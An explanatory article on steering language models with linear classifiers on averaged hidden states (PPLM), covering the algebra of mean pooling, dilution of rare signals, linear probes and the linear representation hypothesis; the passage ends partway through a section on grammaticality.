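# Steering a language model with a linear classifier on its averaged hidden states: what such classifiers can and cannot capture

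## Language models, hidden states and the plug-in classifier

A plug-in attribute classifier is a small linear classifier that steers a trained language model towards some property of text, such as positive sentiment, without changing the model's parameters. It averages the vectors that the model computes as it processes a text and turns the average into one score, which is higher for texts with the property. Because the score changes smoothly with the vectors, a program can calculate how to alter them to raise the score, which changes the words the model produces next.

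The best-known system of this kind is the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM). Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues built it on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and described it in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). Given the prompt "The potato", the unsteered model wrote about potatoes and cauliflower being in season. With the classifier set to positive, it produced a cheerful note about a family recipe for potato chips, and with the classifier set to negative, it produced a warning that potatoes make people fat and damage the immune system. But an average of vectors is a crude summary of a text, and it is not obvious which properties of the text the average preserves, or which of those a program can control.

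### From tokens to the next word

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The part written so far is the prefix. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens mostly coincide with words, while a German example of twelve words in the same textbook comes to 27 tokens. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole text x:

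p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are networks made of stacked layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, which has 1,024 numbers in the version of GPT-2 that PPLM uses. Each layer then adds to the vector at each position in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward step uses only the vector at that position. The vector at position i after layer l is called a hidden state, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write it as xᵢˡ in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added.

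A hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it, because attention reaches only backwards. The chapter on transformers in Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* gives an example. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" refers to the chicken, but if "tired" is replaced with "wide", it refers to the road. The last word tells the reader which meaning is intended but does not change the hidden state at "it", which may therefore carry traces of both readings.

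In the attention step, the model computes three vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the current query with the key of every position up to the current one, turns these products into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values multiplied by those weights. The keys and values of past tokens do not change as new tokens are added, so programs store them instead of recomputing them each time. Earlier text affects later predictions only through these stored keys and values. Dathathri and colleagues therefore chose to alter them, which makes the model continue as though the earlier text had been slightly different.

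In the final step, the model multiplies the top-layer state at the last position by a matrix with one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives a raw number, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Because training shapes the top-layer states to predict the next token, they usually represent that token more than the current one, as Jurafsky and Martin point out. PPLM's classifier works on these same states, and any information they hold about sentiment is presumably there because it helps to predict words.

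### The classifier and three measures

An attribute, in what follows, is any property of a text that people can label: sentiment, topic, toxicity. To build an attribute classifier, researchers collect labelled texts, run each through the language model without changing the model, and average the hidden states over all token positions into a single vector h̄. They then fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that the score

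s = w · h̄ + b

is high for texts with the attribute and low for the others. The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), converts the score into a probability: a score of 0 becomes 0.5, and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. "Linear" means that every number in h̄ contributes its own weighted amount to the score, with no interactions between them. For an attribute with several grades, there is one weight vector per grade and a softmax over the scores. When researchers use such a classifier to find out what the hidden states contain, they call it a probe.

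The whole classifier amounts to about a thousand parameters per attribute, against 345 million in the GPT-2 model that it steers.

The AUROC, one of three measures that recur throughout this literature, is the chance that a random text with the attribute scores above a random text without it. If two positive reviews score 2.0 and 0.5 and two negative ones score 1.0 and −1.0, the positive review scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on how the texts are ranked, so a classifier can have a perfect AUROC even if its threshold is in the wrong place.

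Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, it is the Nth root of the inverse of the text's probability. The textbook's chapter on *N-gram Language Models* gives the example of the five-word text "red red red red blue". A model that gives three colours equal probability has a perplexity of 3 on this text, while one that gives red 0.8 and blue 0.1 has a perplexity of (0.8⁴ · 0.1)^(−1/5) = 1.89. Steering researchers use low perplexity as a sign of fluency, usually measuring it with a second language model. It is a rough sign because repetitive text is also easy to predict.

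The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's for each outcome, then average these logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities. If steering changes the probabilities of two possible next tokens from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

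### Multiplying two probabilities

An ordinary language model supplies p(x), the probability of a text. Someone who wants positive text needs p(x|a), the probability of a text given that it has attribute a. Bayes' rule connects them:

p(x|a) = p(x) · p(a|x) / p(a)

The denominator is the same for every text and affects only the scaling, so the relation is usually written as p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x). A classifier estimates the factor p(a|x), the probability that a given text has the attribute.

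Suppose a model could write only three restaurant reviews: a neutral one with probability 0.6, a contented one with 0.3 and an ecstatic one with 0.1. The classifier gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 of being positive. Multiplying the two probabilities for each review gives 0.06, 0.15 and 0.09, and dividing by their sum gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The contented review is now the most likely, although the neutral one has the highest probability under the language model alone and the ecstatic one has the highest classifier score.

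The classifier can be small because the language model p(x), which is already trained, supplies the grammar, facts and style. The classifier only has to tell apart texts that the model might produce. It also plays no part in training the model, so a user can exchange it for another, or multiply in a second one to ask for text that is both political and negative.

Nobody can carry out the multiplication exactly, because GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of only twenty tokens. One approximation is reranking, which means generating several texts and keeping the one with the highest score. PPLM's main approximation is to follow the classifier's gradient, the direction in which a small change to the stored keys and values raises log p(a|x) fastest.

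The older alternative was to train a model for p(x|a) directly. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained *CTRL*, a model with 1.63 billion parameters, from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text in which every sequence began with a control code marking its source. Given the prompt "A knife", the model writes a stabbing scene with the code for horror fiction and a satisfied customer's review with the code for product reviews. This method gives strong control because the model learns the conditional distribution itself. But training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores, and a user who wants an attribute outside the list of codes has to train again.

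Fine-tuning, or further training an existing model on suitable text, takes fewer resources than that but still requires a separate change to the model for each attribute. Standard fine-tuning updates all the parameters. Newer techniques train only small added matrices, which users can swap in and out much like classifiers, so the argument that using a classifier saves resources was stronger in 2019 than it is today.

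Keskar and colleagues thought that a prompt could give only "a rough guide or starting point", which was fair for the models of the time. Developers have since begun training models on hundreds of thousands of instructions and answers, as Jurafsky and Martin describe, and a plain request for a cheerful tone now usually works. A classifier still lets its user set the strength of the steering numerically, with zero giving the original model, and specify an attribute by labelled examples when nobody can describe it well. However, the user needs access to the model's hidden states.

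### From images to text

The idea of joining a classifier to an unchanged generator came to PPLM from work on images. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, which appeared at a conference in 2017, combined a network that generates images with a replaceable "condition" network that determines what the image should show. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the gradient of log p(x|y), for an image x and a class y, splits into two parts that a program can compute separately:

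new x = x + ε₁ · ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|x)/∂x + noise

The ε₁ term moves the image towards images in general, the ε₂ term moves it towards the chosen class, and the noise adds variety. With ε₁ at zero, the procedure tends to end in "fooling" examples, images that people cannot recognise but that the classifier assigns to the class with high confidence. The p(x) term is meant to prevent this. In an earlier version of the method, a generator trained on pictures of objects could produce images of ballrooms and jail cells when combined with a classifier for places.

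Nguyen and colleagues expected the approach to carry over to other kinds of data, and one of them, Jason Yosinski, was later a senior author of the PPLM paper. PPLM differs from the image system in two ways. First, text consists of discrete tokens, with no small step from "good" to "great", so PPLM makes its small steps in the hidden states. Second, the image system used a separate deep network to recognise classes, whereas PPLM uses a single linear layer on top of states that the language model computes anyway. This second change accounts for most of the reduction in computation. It also raises most of the doubts about the method, because the formula for p(x|a) is sound only to the extent that the classifier estimates p(a|x) well.

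### Five premises

The method of Dathathri and colleagues depends on five premises, though they don't list them. Each can be false even if the others are true.

1. The attribute can be read from hidden states linearly. A language model might represent a property in a form that only a more complicated classifier could extract, or might not represent it at all. Then no choice of w and b will separate the texts.

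2. Averaging over tokens keeps the signal. In a comment of a hundred tokens, each state makes up one hundredth of h̄. That may do no harm to a property that colours a whole text, such as sentiment in a short review. A property that rests on one phrase, or on the order of the parts, is a harder case.

3. Raising the score changes the text in the intended way. High accuracy on labelled texts does not establish this. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probes, a teaching page from a research group that studies the insides of neural networks, warns that accuracy shows only that the information is accessible, not that the model uses it causally. A change to the states might raise the score and leave the writing alone, or damage it.

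4. The classifier judges unfinished text correctly. Applied one token at a time, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each possible next token by the chance that the finished text will have the attribute. PPLM's sentiment classifier learned from complete inputs, yet during generation it scores a prefix plus a blend of possible next tokens. A review that opens with praise before turning hostile would mislead it, even if it classifies the whole review perfectly.

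5. The score follows the attribute itself, not something that went with it in the training data. PPLM's sentiment classifier learned from film reviews, and Dathathri and colleagues took its success on openings such as "The country" as a sign of generality. Their published samples also allow a less flattering reading. Under positive steering, "The chicken" turned into a restaurant review and "The country" into an advertisement for a painting event. Two samples prove little, but a classifier that had partly learned the style of reviews and publicity would have produced much the same. The p(x) term offers no protection here, since an advertisement is perfectly fluent English.

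## What a linear score on an average computes

We can largely test the second premise, that averaging keeps the signal, with simple algebra. The classifier has so few parts that we can derive its behaviour on any set of hidden states from its definition, without an experiment.

### The exact definition

A text of T tokens gives T top-layer hidden states, h₁ to h_T, each a vector of d numbers. Mean pooling turns them into one vector of the same size:

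h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T

The score is again s = w · h̄ + b, with p as the corresponding probability. Training chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for each text is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label. If p is 0.88, the loss is 0.13 for a text that has the attribute and 2.12 for a text that lacks it, because the correct label then has a probability of only 0.12. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) used the same method when they applied PPLM to a chatbot in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*.

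A classifier with *a* classes has *d* × *a* weights and *a* constants. With five grades of sentiment and GPT-2's 1,024-number states, it has 1,024 × 5 + 5 = 5,125 parameters. None of them is tied to a position in the text, so the classifier cannot learn, for example, that the last sentence of a review matters most.

This is enough for some tasks. Madotto and colleagues report F1 scores, which penalise both missed cases and false alarms and are 100 for a perfect classifier. Their linear classifiers scored 91 on the topic of news articles, compared with 95 for the best specialised system, and 80 on the type of utterance in a dialogue, compared with 86. On five grades of sentiment in film reviews, they scored only 47, compared with 56.

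### The score of the average is the average of the scores

The dot product of w with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products. Therefore

w · h̄ + b = [(w · h₁ + b) + (w · h₂ + b) + … + (w · h_T + b)] / T

The constant b is unchanged because the average of T copies of b is b. Each term in brackets is a token score, the score that the classifier would give to a text consisting of that one state. The classifier in effect scores every token separately with the same weights and then averages the results, so "the" and the final full stop count as much as "delicious" in the average.

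Token scores can be of any size, so tokens with equal weight can have unequal influence on the average. One token at +9 offsets nine tokens at −1. The identity does not hold for probabilities. The score of that ten-token text is 0 and its probability is 0.5, but converting each token score into a probability and then averaging would give 0.34.

Researchers label whole texts, not single tokens, so the token scores are a by-product of training. They can still be informative, as *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) showed with images. The paper's network averages its last layer over all positions in a picture and applies a linear classifier to the result, so each class score is a sum of contributions from each position. In a picture of someone brushing their teeth, a plot of these contributions highlighted the toothbrush, although the training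 labels covered only whole pictures. On a standard test of locating objects, the method had an error rate of 37.1%, close to the 34.2% of a network trained on marked locations. Colouring the words of a text by their token scores similarly shows which words are responsible for a classifier's decision.

### What the average leaves out

An average doesn't depend on order, so shuffling the T states doesn't change the score. Shuffling the words can change it, because the model would then compute different states. The classifier can use information about order only if the individual states contain it, which makes rhyme and syntax obvious properties to test.

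The average also measures how prevalent a signal is, and not whether it occurs. Suppose that a classifier for toxicity gives one slur a token score of +9 and every other token −1. The score of the whole text is then 10/T − 1, and it falls as the polite remainder grows:

| Tokens in the text | Score | Probability of toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 100 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
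| 200 | −0.95 | 0.28 |

A text with no slur scores −1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. The slur therefore raises the probability by about one percentage point in a 200-token comment.

Moving the threshold does not solve this, because no threshold can separate two texts with equal scores. Twenty tokens at −0.5 each, perhaps a mildly irritable comment, have the same average as one token at +9 and nineteen at −1. Retraining may find a better w, but under any w, a strong signal on one token can contribute as much to the average as a weak signal on many. Taking the maximum token score instead of the mean would give the second text a 9, however many −1 tokens it contained.

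Some uses of steering require a property to occur at least once, which a linear score on an average cannot express. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues also tried a simpler attribute model, a list of topic words whose total probability the program raises. They wanted a listed word to appear at least once in a passage, not at every step, and scaled their updates accordingly.

*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) proves a general result about dilution for a simplified one-layer transformer. It gives an upper limit on the probability that a small change in the input moves the pooled vector by more than a given distance. This limit is lower by a factor of √T for mean pooling than for the last token's state. The factor is √T rather than T because the result allows changes spread over all tokens, whereas a change confined to one state moves the mean by only 1/T of its size.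 Both limits contain a constant that grows with the length of the text, so the theorem compares the pooling rules but does not prove that a longer text is less sensitive than a shorter one.

Third, averaging loses the spread of the token scores. A hotel review with ten tokens at +3 about the room and ten at −3 about the service has a score of 0, and so does a flat description with twenty tokens at 0. A reader would call the first mixed and the second neutral. A separate classifier for "mixed" could tell them apart, but only if the states contain some direction that marks mixed reviews, for instance at "but" and "although".

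How much this matters in practice depends on how much the states within a text differ from one another. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, using an index from 0 to 1 that is high when two texts have similar means but different spreads. The index averaged 0.396 for BERT, a general-purpose model that reads text in both directions, and 0.018 for GTE, a version of BERT trained further to produce useful averages. GTE scored lower because the token states within each text had moved close together. Most of the other models with such training also improved, though one got worse. This is a good defence of averaging in search engines and similar systems, which use models with this training, but a weaker one of averaging in PPLM, because nobody trained GPT-2 to make the mean of its states informative.

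### The same push at every position

To steer with the classifier, a program needs to know how a change in each hidden state would affect log p. The calculation has two steps. If the score rises by a small amount, log p rises by 1 − p times that amount. And the score depends on each state hᵢ through the term w · hᵢ / T, so its gradient with respect to hᵢ is w / T. Multiplying the two gives

∂ log p / ∂hᵢ = (1 − p) · w / T

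The right-hand side does not depend on i. In the text of twenty tokens above, p is 0.38, and the gradient at every state is 0.031 · w, so the state at the slur gets the same push as the other nineteen. To reduce toxicity, the program instead follows the gradient of log(1 − p), which is −p · w / T and is also the same at every state. With several classes, the push towards class k points along w_k minus the average of all the weight vectors, weighted by the current class probabilities. This direction changes as the probabilities change, but it is still the same at every position.

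The most direct way to use this result is to add a multiple c of the vector w to the top-layer state each time the model predicts a token. The logits are that state multiplied by a matrix, here W, so the new ones are

W(h + c · w) = W h + c · W w

The second term contains one number for each token in the vocabulary. It does not depend on h, so it is the same at every step, whatever the text. (This is exact if the program adds c · w after the rescaling that models apply just before this multiplication.) Steering of this kind therefore amounts to a fixed list of bonuses and penalties for words. If the list gives "delicious" a bonus of 1 and "awful" a penalty of 1, the odds of "delicious" against "awful" rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, after "The soup was". They rise by the same factor after "The soup was not", where favoring "delicious" makes a complaint more likely.

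Dathathri and colleagues compared PPLM with a baseline that works almost exactly like this. It multiplied the probability of every word on a topic list by 11, which is the same as adding 2.4 to its logit. Human judges rated 36% of the baseline's texts as on topic, compared with 48% of PPLM's. PPLM also used reranking, but it still reached 47% without it in a separate comparison. They explain the difference by saying that a fixed bonus cannot raise the probability of related words missing from the list. Such words did appear with PPLM. In one sample steered towards science, "question" and "philosophers" came before "laws", the first word from the list.

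PPLM avoids the fixed bias because it changes the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, and most of the model's computation happens after that point. At each new step, the current query determines how much weight each stored position gets, and so how much each change affects the result. That result then passes through feedforward steps and further layers, which are nonlinear. The algebra therefore allows the same change to the stored vectors to raise "delicious" after "was" and "bland" after "was not", but does not guarantee it.

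### Words and states

The examples so far gave each word a fixed token score, as if "bad" always had the same hidden state. On that assumption, "not bad at all" would get a negative score although it is praise. With −1 for "not", −4 for "bad" and 0 for the other two words, the score is −1.25.

Averaging can still give the right score because hidden states are contextual. By the time the model has processed "bad" in a phrase such as "not bad", attention has brought in information from "not", so the state at "bad" may well have a positive token score. Averaging limits how the classifier can use the states, but a single state can already represent the meaning of several words.

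There is direct evidence for this in GPT-2 small, a smaller version of the model that PPLM steers. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a sentiment direction, a vector whose dot product with a hidden state is high for positive words and low for negative ones. They tracked this dot product through the layers on a small sample of 27 examples of negation, such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". When they found the direction with logistic regression, the kind of classifier PPLM uses, the dot product at the negated word flipped between the first and tenth layers in every example. With four other ways of finding the direction, it flipped in 78% to 96% of the examples.

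To capture how negation changes sentiment, the model has to combine "not" with the word it negates, as well as copy "not" to that word's position. If the model only added a fixed vector n for "not" to the negated word's state, the token score would change by w · n for both "not good" and "not bad", but sentiment requires changes in opposite directions. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both copying and combining in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". By the fourth layer, a linear classifier at the negated phrase could detect the "not" almost perfectly. In the middle layers, attention then produced vectors for the negated idea as a whole, such as "solid" for "not gas", in more than 80% of the examples.

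Yet the two models gave the right answer to only about half of the negated prompts. Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention in later layers, which favoured words associated with the plain phrase. PPLM's classifier uses the top layer, so the states it reads come after this interference. Negation can also be hard to recover from an average of newer models' states. In *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), a comparison of pooling rules, neither linear nor non-linear probes did much better than chance at telling passages full of negations from versions without them.

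Context also reduces the dilution problem. Hidden states after a slur may carry a trace of it, which would help the model predict the next words because abusive comments tend to stay abusive. Suppose that a slur in position 50 of the same 200-token comment raises every later token score from −1 to +0.5. The comment then scores 0.175, and the classifier flags it. With the slur in position 190, only ten tokens follow, and the score is −0.875. The classifier has no parameters for position, but it is far more sensitive to an early slur than to a late one because the hidden states depend on token order.

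Tigges and colleagues found such traces for sentiment, with models storing the sentiment of a clause at neutral places such as commas and names. When they removed the sentiment direction at all positions, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy in classifying film reviews, and it lost 36% when they removed the direction only at commas. A comma can therefore add a strong token score to the average because of the sentiment of the clause before it.

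### What earlier states cannot contain

The reply has a limit, because a token's hidden state in these models cannot depend on later tokens. The negation in "not bad" comes first, so it can affect the state at "bad", but the clue to sarcasm often comes last, as in "Great service, if you enjoy waiting." When the model processes "Great", nothing has yet suggested a complaint. If "Great" and "service" have token scores of +3 each, those scores remain in the average however the sentence ends. The six other tokens, including the punctuation, must then average below −1 for the overall score to be negative. They may do so if the later states represent the sarcasm strongly enough.

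Rhetorical questions are a related case, since their literal wording is also misleading. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of two large models to tell rhetorical questions from real ones in Twitter and Reddit posts. With the mean difference as the weight vector, averaged states and the last token's state both gave an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.65 in early layers. In deeper layers, the last token reached about 0.8 and generally did better than the average. On the Reddit posts, which had more context, results for averaged states varied sharply from layer to layer, and Yao and colleagues suggest that averaging can "dilute rhetorical signals". The small Reddit training set (384 examples, against 3,200 for Twitter) may explain part of the instability, but the last token gave steadier results on the same posts.

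A published sample from PPLM shows what this limit means for steering. Dathathri and colleagues gave the model the opening "The food is awful" and steered it towards positive sentiment at two to three times the usual strength. The model continued with "but there is also the music, the story and the magic!" and then recommended a rock musical. Judged by the classifier's score, this is a success, even though the complaint about the food still stands. If the four opening words have token scores of −3, twelve later tokens at +1 are enough to cancel them, and any more make the score positive.

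In *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024) used pairs of sentences that begin alike to isolate the problem. "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings" have identical states for the first three words, so their averages look more similar than their meanings are. In tests with Mistral-7B on sentences built this way, mean pooling often ranked the wrong sentence as closer to a third. Using only the last token solved the problem on clean sentences but performed poorly once the researchers appended a random token to each. Their remedy was to feed in the text twice and average only the second copy, whose states can draw on the whole of the first. This raised the model's results by nearly ten points over a range of tasks that use text vectors. Those tasks measured similarity and classification on complete texts,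 so a classifier that judges finished reviews could use the same remedy. During generation, a program would have to feed in the prefix again at every step, and the states still could not reflect later words that might reverse its meaning, because the model has not generated them yet.

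## Can an attribute be read from hidden states by a linear classifier?

The algebra of pooling assumes that a useful weight vector w exists. Whether it exists depends on what the language model learned in training, so we can find out only by experiment. The usual experiment is to train a probe and measure its accuracy on new texts. People draw three different conclusions from high accuracy.

The weakest conclusion is that the attribute can be decoded, meaning that some linear function of the hidden states predicts the label. A stronger one is that the model represents the attribute as a direction, so that changing only this attribute of a text moves its hidden states by a multiple of one fixed vector. The strongest is that the model uses the direction, and that moving a state along it changes the output to match. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) complain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation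 Hypothesis* that researchers often conflate forming a representation with using it.

If most of the positive reviews in a training set are about hotels and most of the negative ones are about airlines, a probe could decode sentiment well by detecting the topic, even if the model had no direction for sentiment. A model can also represent a property as a direction that a linear probe reads badly. For example, if three properties are stored as unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a probe along the first vector measures the strength of the first property minus half the strength of each of the other two. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore distinguishes linear representation from "linear accessibility", and proves that non-linear decoding can achieve more than linear decoding. Linear probes need not be severely limited, though, because the number of features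 they can read still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea that language models represent high-level properties as directions is the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave it a precise form for properties that distinguish pairs of words, such as "king" and "queen". If h is the top-layer state and u is a word's column in the final matrix, the softmax gives

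log [p(queen) / p(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

because the denominators cancel. If the differences "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and so on all point along one vector g, then h · g, up to a positive factor, gives the log-odds for every such pair. In that case g is a linear probe for the gender of the next word, and nobody had to train it on labelled texts.

The same equation covers steering. Adding c · v to the state changes the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by c · v · (u_queen − u_king). A suitable v has a positive dot product with g and a dot product of zero with the directions for unrelated properties, such as capitalisation. The vector used to steer a property therefore generally differs from the one used to read it. Park and colleagues convert one into the other using the covariance matrix of the word vectors.

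For 26 of the 27 properties tested in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the differences between paired words lined up with the average difference (computed without the pair under test) much better than the differences between random words did. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part. A French–Spanish direction built from single words also separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the male–female direction did not. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and at the highest strength "king" dropped out of the top five.

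Training may favour such directions in general. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified model of language with hidden yes-or-no concepts, that learning the right next-word probabilities leads to linear representations of those concepts. The nearly right angles between unrelated directions are weaker evidence of meaningful structure than Park and colleagues took them to be. According to *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, such angles turn up practically everywhere, including where they should not.

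These results concern choices between words and apply only to the top layer. PPLM's classifier does read top-layer states, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear signals in lower layers. Lee and colleagues report that for sentiment and toxicity, probing and steering both work best in the middle layers and less well towards the top. Nobody has fully explained this gap between theory and experiment.

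*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, and Lee and colleagues argue that a testable version must name the model, layer, feature and data. One of their examples is a small network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A poor result can therefore mean that the labels don't match the categories the model uses.

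### Sentiment as a direction

The evidence for sentiment is unusually good, and some of it predates PPLM. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, to predict text one byte at a time. The network summarised the text it had read in 4,096 numbers, and they fitted a linear sentiment classifier to these. They penalised the sum of the classifier's absolute weights, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. OpenAI reports that the classifier used surprisingly few of the numbers, and that one "sentiment neuron" was highly predictive by itself. The classifier set a record on a standard set of film-review sentences, and with a handful of labelled examples it matched strong systems trained on the full data.

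A single neuron is a special case of a direction, where w has only one non-zero entry. When Radford and colleagues overwrote the sentiment neuron's value during generation, the text became positive or negative accordingly. So the same neuron could be used both to read sentiment and to control it, two years before PPLM. This was a favourable case, though, because the model was trained on reviews, and tracking whether the reviewer is pleased helps predict the text of a review.

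For a transformer trained on general text, the best evidence comes from the removal experiments of Tigges and colleagues. When they removed the model's sentiment direction, its accuracy on film reviews fell too far for the direction to have been decodable but unused. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger commercial model.

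### What a probe can achieve without the model's help

For most attributes, researchers have reported only a probe's accuracy and have not run removal experiments. A probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with whether the model represents the attribute itself.

A probe on averaged hidden states may only be counting words. If each word had the same hidden state in every context, the probe would be a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight and ignores order. To check, researchers train a bag-of-words classifier on the same labelled texts and compare its accuracy with the probe's. Only the probe's gain in accuracy can be credited to the model's processing of context. This gain is probably small for topics such as sport or finance.

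Comparing layers gives similar information, because the earliest layers hold little beyond the words themselves. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) trained probes on small models to recover the topic, theme, style and narrative feature requested for each children's story. Each probe learned how to pool the tokens and then applied a linear layer. In the larger models, accuracy was about 30% lower near the first layers than at its best, so the later layers made these properties easier to read. The labels were noisy, since GPT-4o-mini, given the story and a list of options, recovered the topic only 49% of the time and the style 14.5%. The probes still did better than GPT-4o-mini in all but the smallest model.

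A probe may also learn the task from its own training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this using parts of speech, such as noun and verb. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word a fixed tag from the 45 part-of-speech tags, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. A model's states can't contain these invented tags, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's "selectivity" as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

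On the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This is a good argument for linear probes, but a linear probe that gets 71% of random tags right is also memorising a lot.

The control task doesn't carry over directly to attributes of whole texts, because the same text rarely occurs twice. A rough equivalent would give every word a random value and label each text by whether its words' values add up to more or less than zero. A classifier that learned these labels easily could exploit almost any pattern of vocabulary.

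Another comparison replaces the trained network with an untrained one. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights and trained the same linear probe on the result. It scored 96.3%, against 96.6% for ELMo's second layer, so ELMo's training on context added almost nothing to accuracy. The random network mixes the vectors of neighbouring words without destroying them, and words and their neighbours are enough to identify most parts of speech. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, because the probe on ELMo relied less on the identity of each word. For an attribute classifier, 90% accuracy is much less impressive if an untrained network supports 88% than if it supports 60%.

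### Features that are not a single direction

A linear probe can also miss information that the hidden states contain. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify which word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. The equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words reached 89.0% accuracy, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 92.3%. That gap closed after they tuned the probes for selectivity, with 91.0% for the simpler probe and 90.5% for the network. However, a network with two hidden layers still reached 92.8%, and they concluded that the simpler probe could not extract some information about sentence structure.

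Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found clear examples of multi-dimensional features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They first trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few learned directions. They then clustered similar directions and reconstructed the states from one cluster at a time. In these reconstructions, the days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order, as did the months. They call a feature irreducible only if it cannot be split into independent parts or into parts that never occur together, which excludes shapes that just combine two separate properties. To test whether models use the circle, they moved the hidden state around it during calendar arithmetic, and the answers changed as predicted. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since found the weekday circle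 in Llama-3.1 8B too.

A linear probe can still detect some attributes of the days of the week when a model represents them on a circle. Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, so a straight line separates them from the other five days, and a probe for "weekend" could be perfectly accurate. No straight line separates Tuesday and Thursday from the rest, because Wednesday lies between them. A probe can therefore be accurate when the underlying representation isn't a direction, and it can also fail on a representation that the model relies on. The known exceptions to linear representation are mostly cyclical or numerical. Sentiment and toxicity seem more likely to be represented along a line, because they run from less to more.

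### Grammaticality, an attribute beyond vocabulary

Sentiment and topic show strongly in word choice, but whether a sentence is grammatical depends much more on how its words fit together. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and Project Gutenberg books and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five consecutive words. One damaged sentence was "They allowed to be credible." In a sample of 5,000 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 judged about 94% of the damaged sentences ungrammatical.

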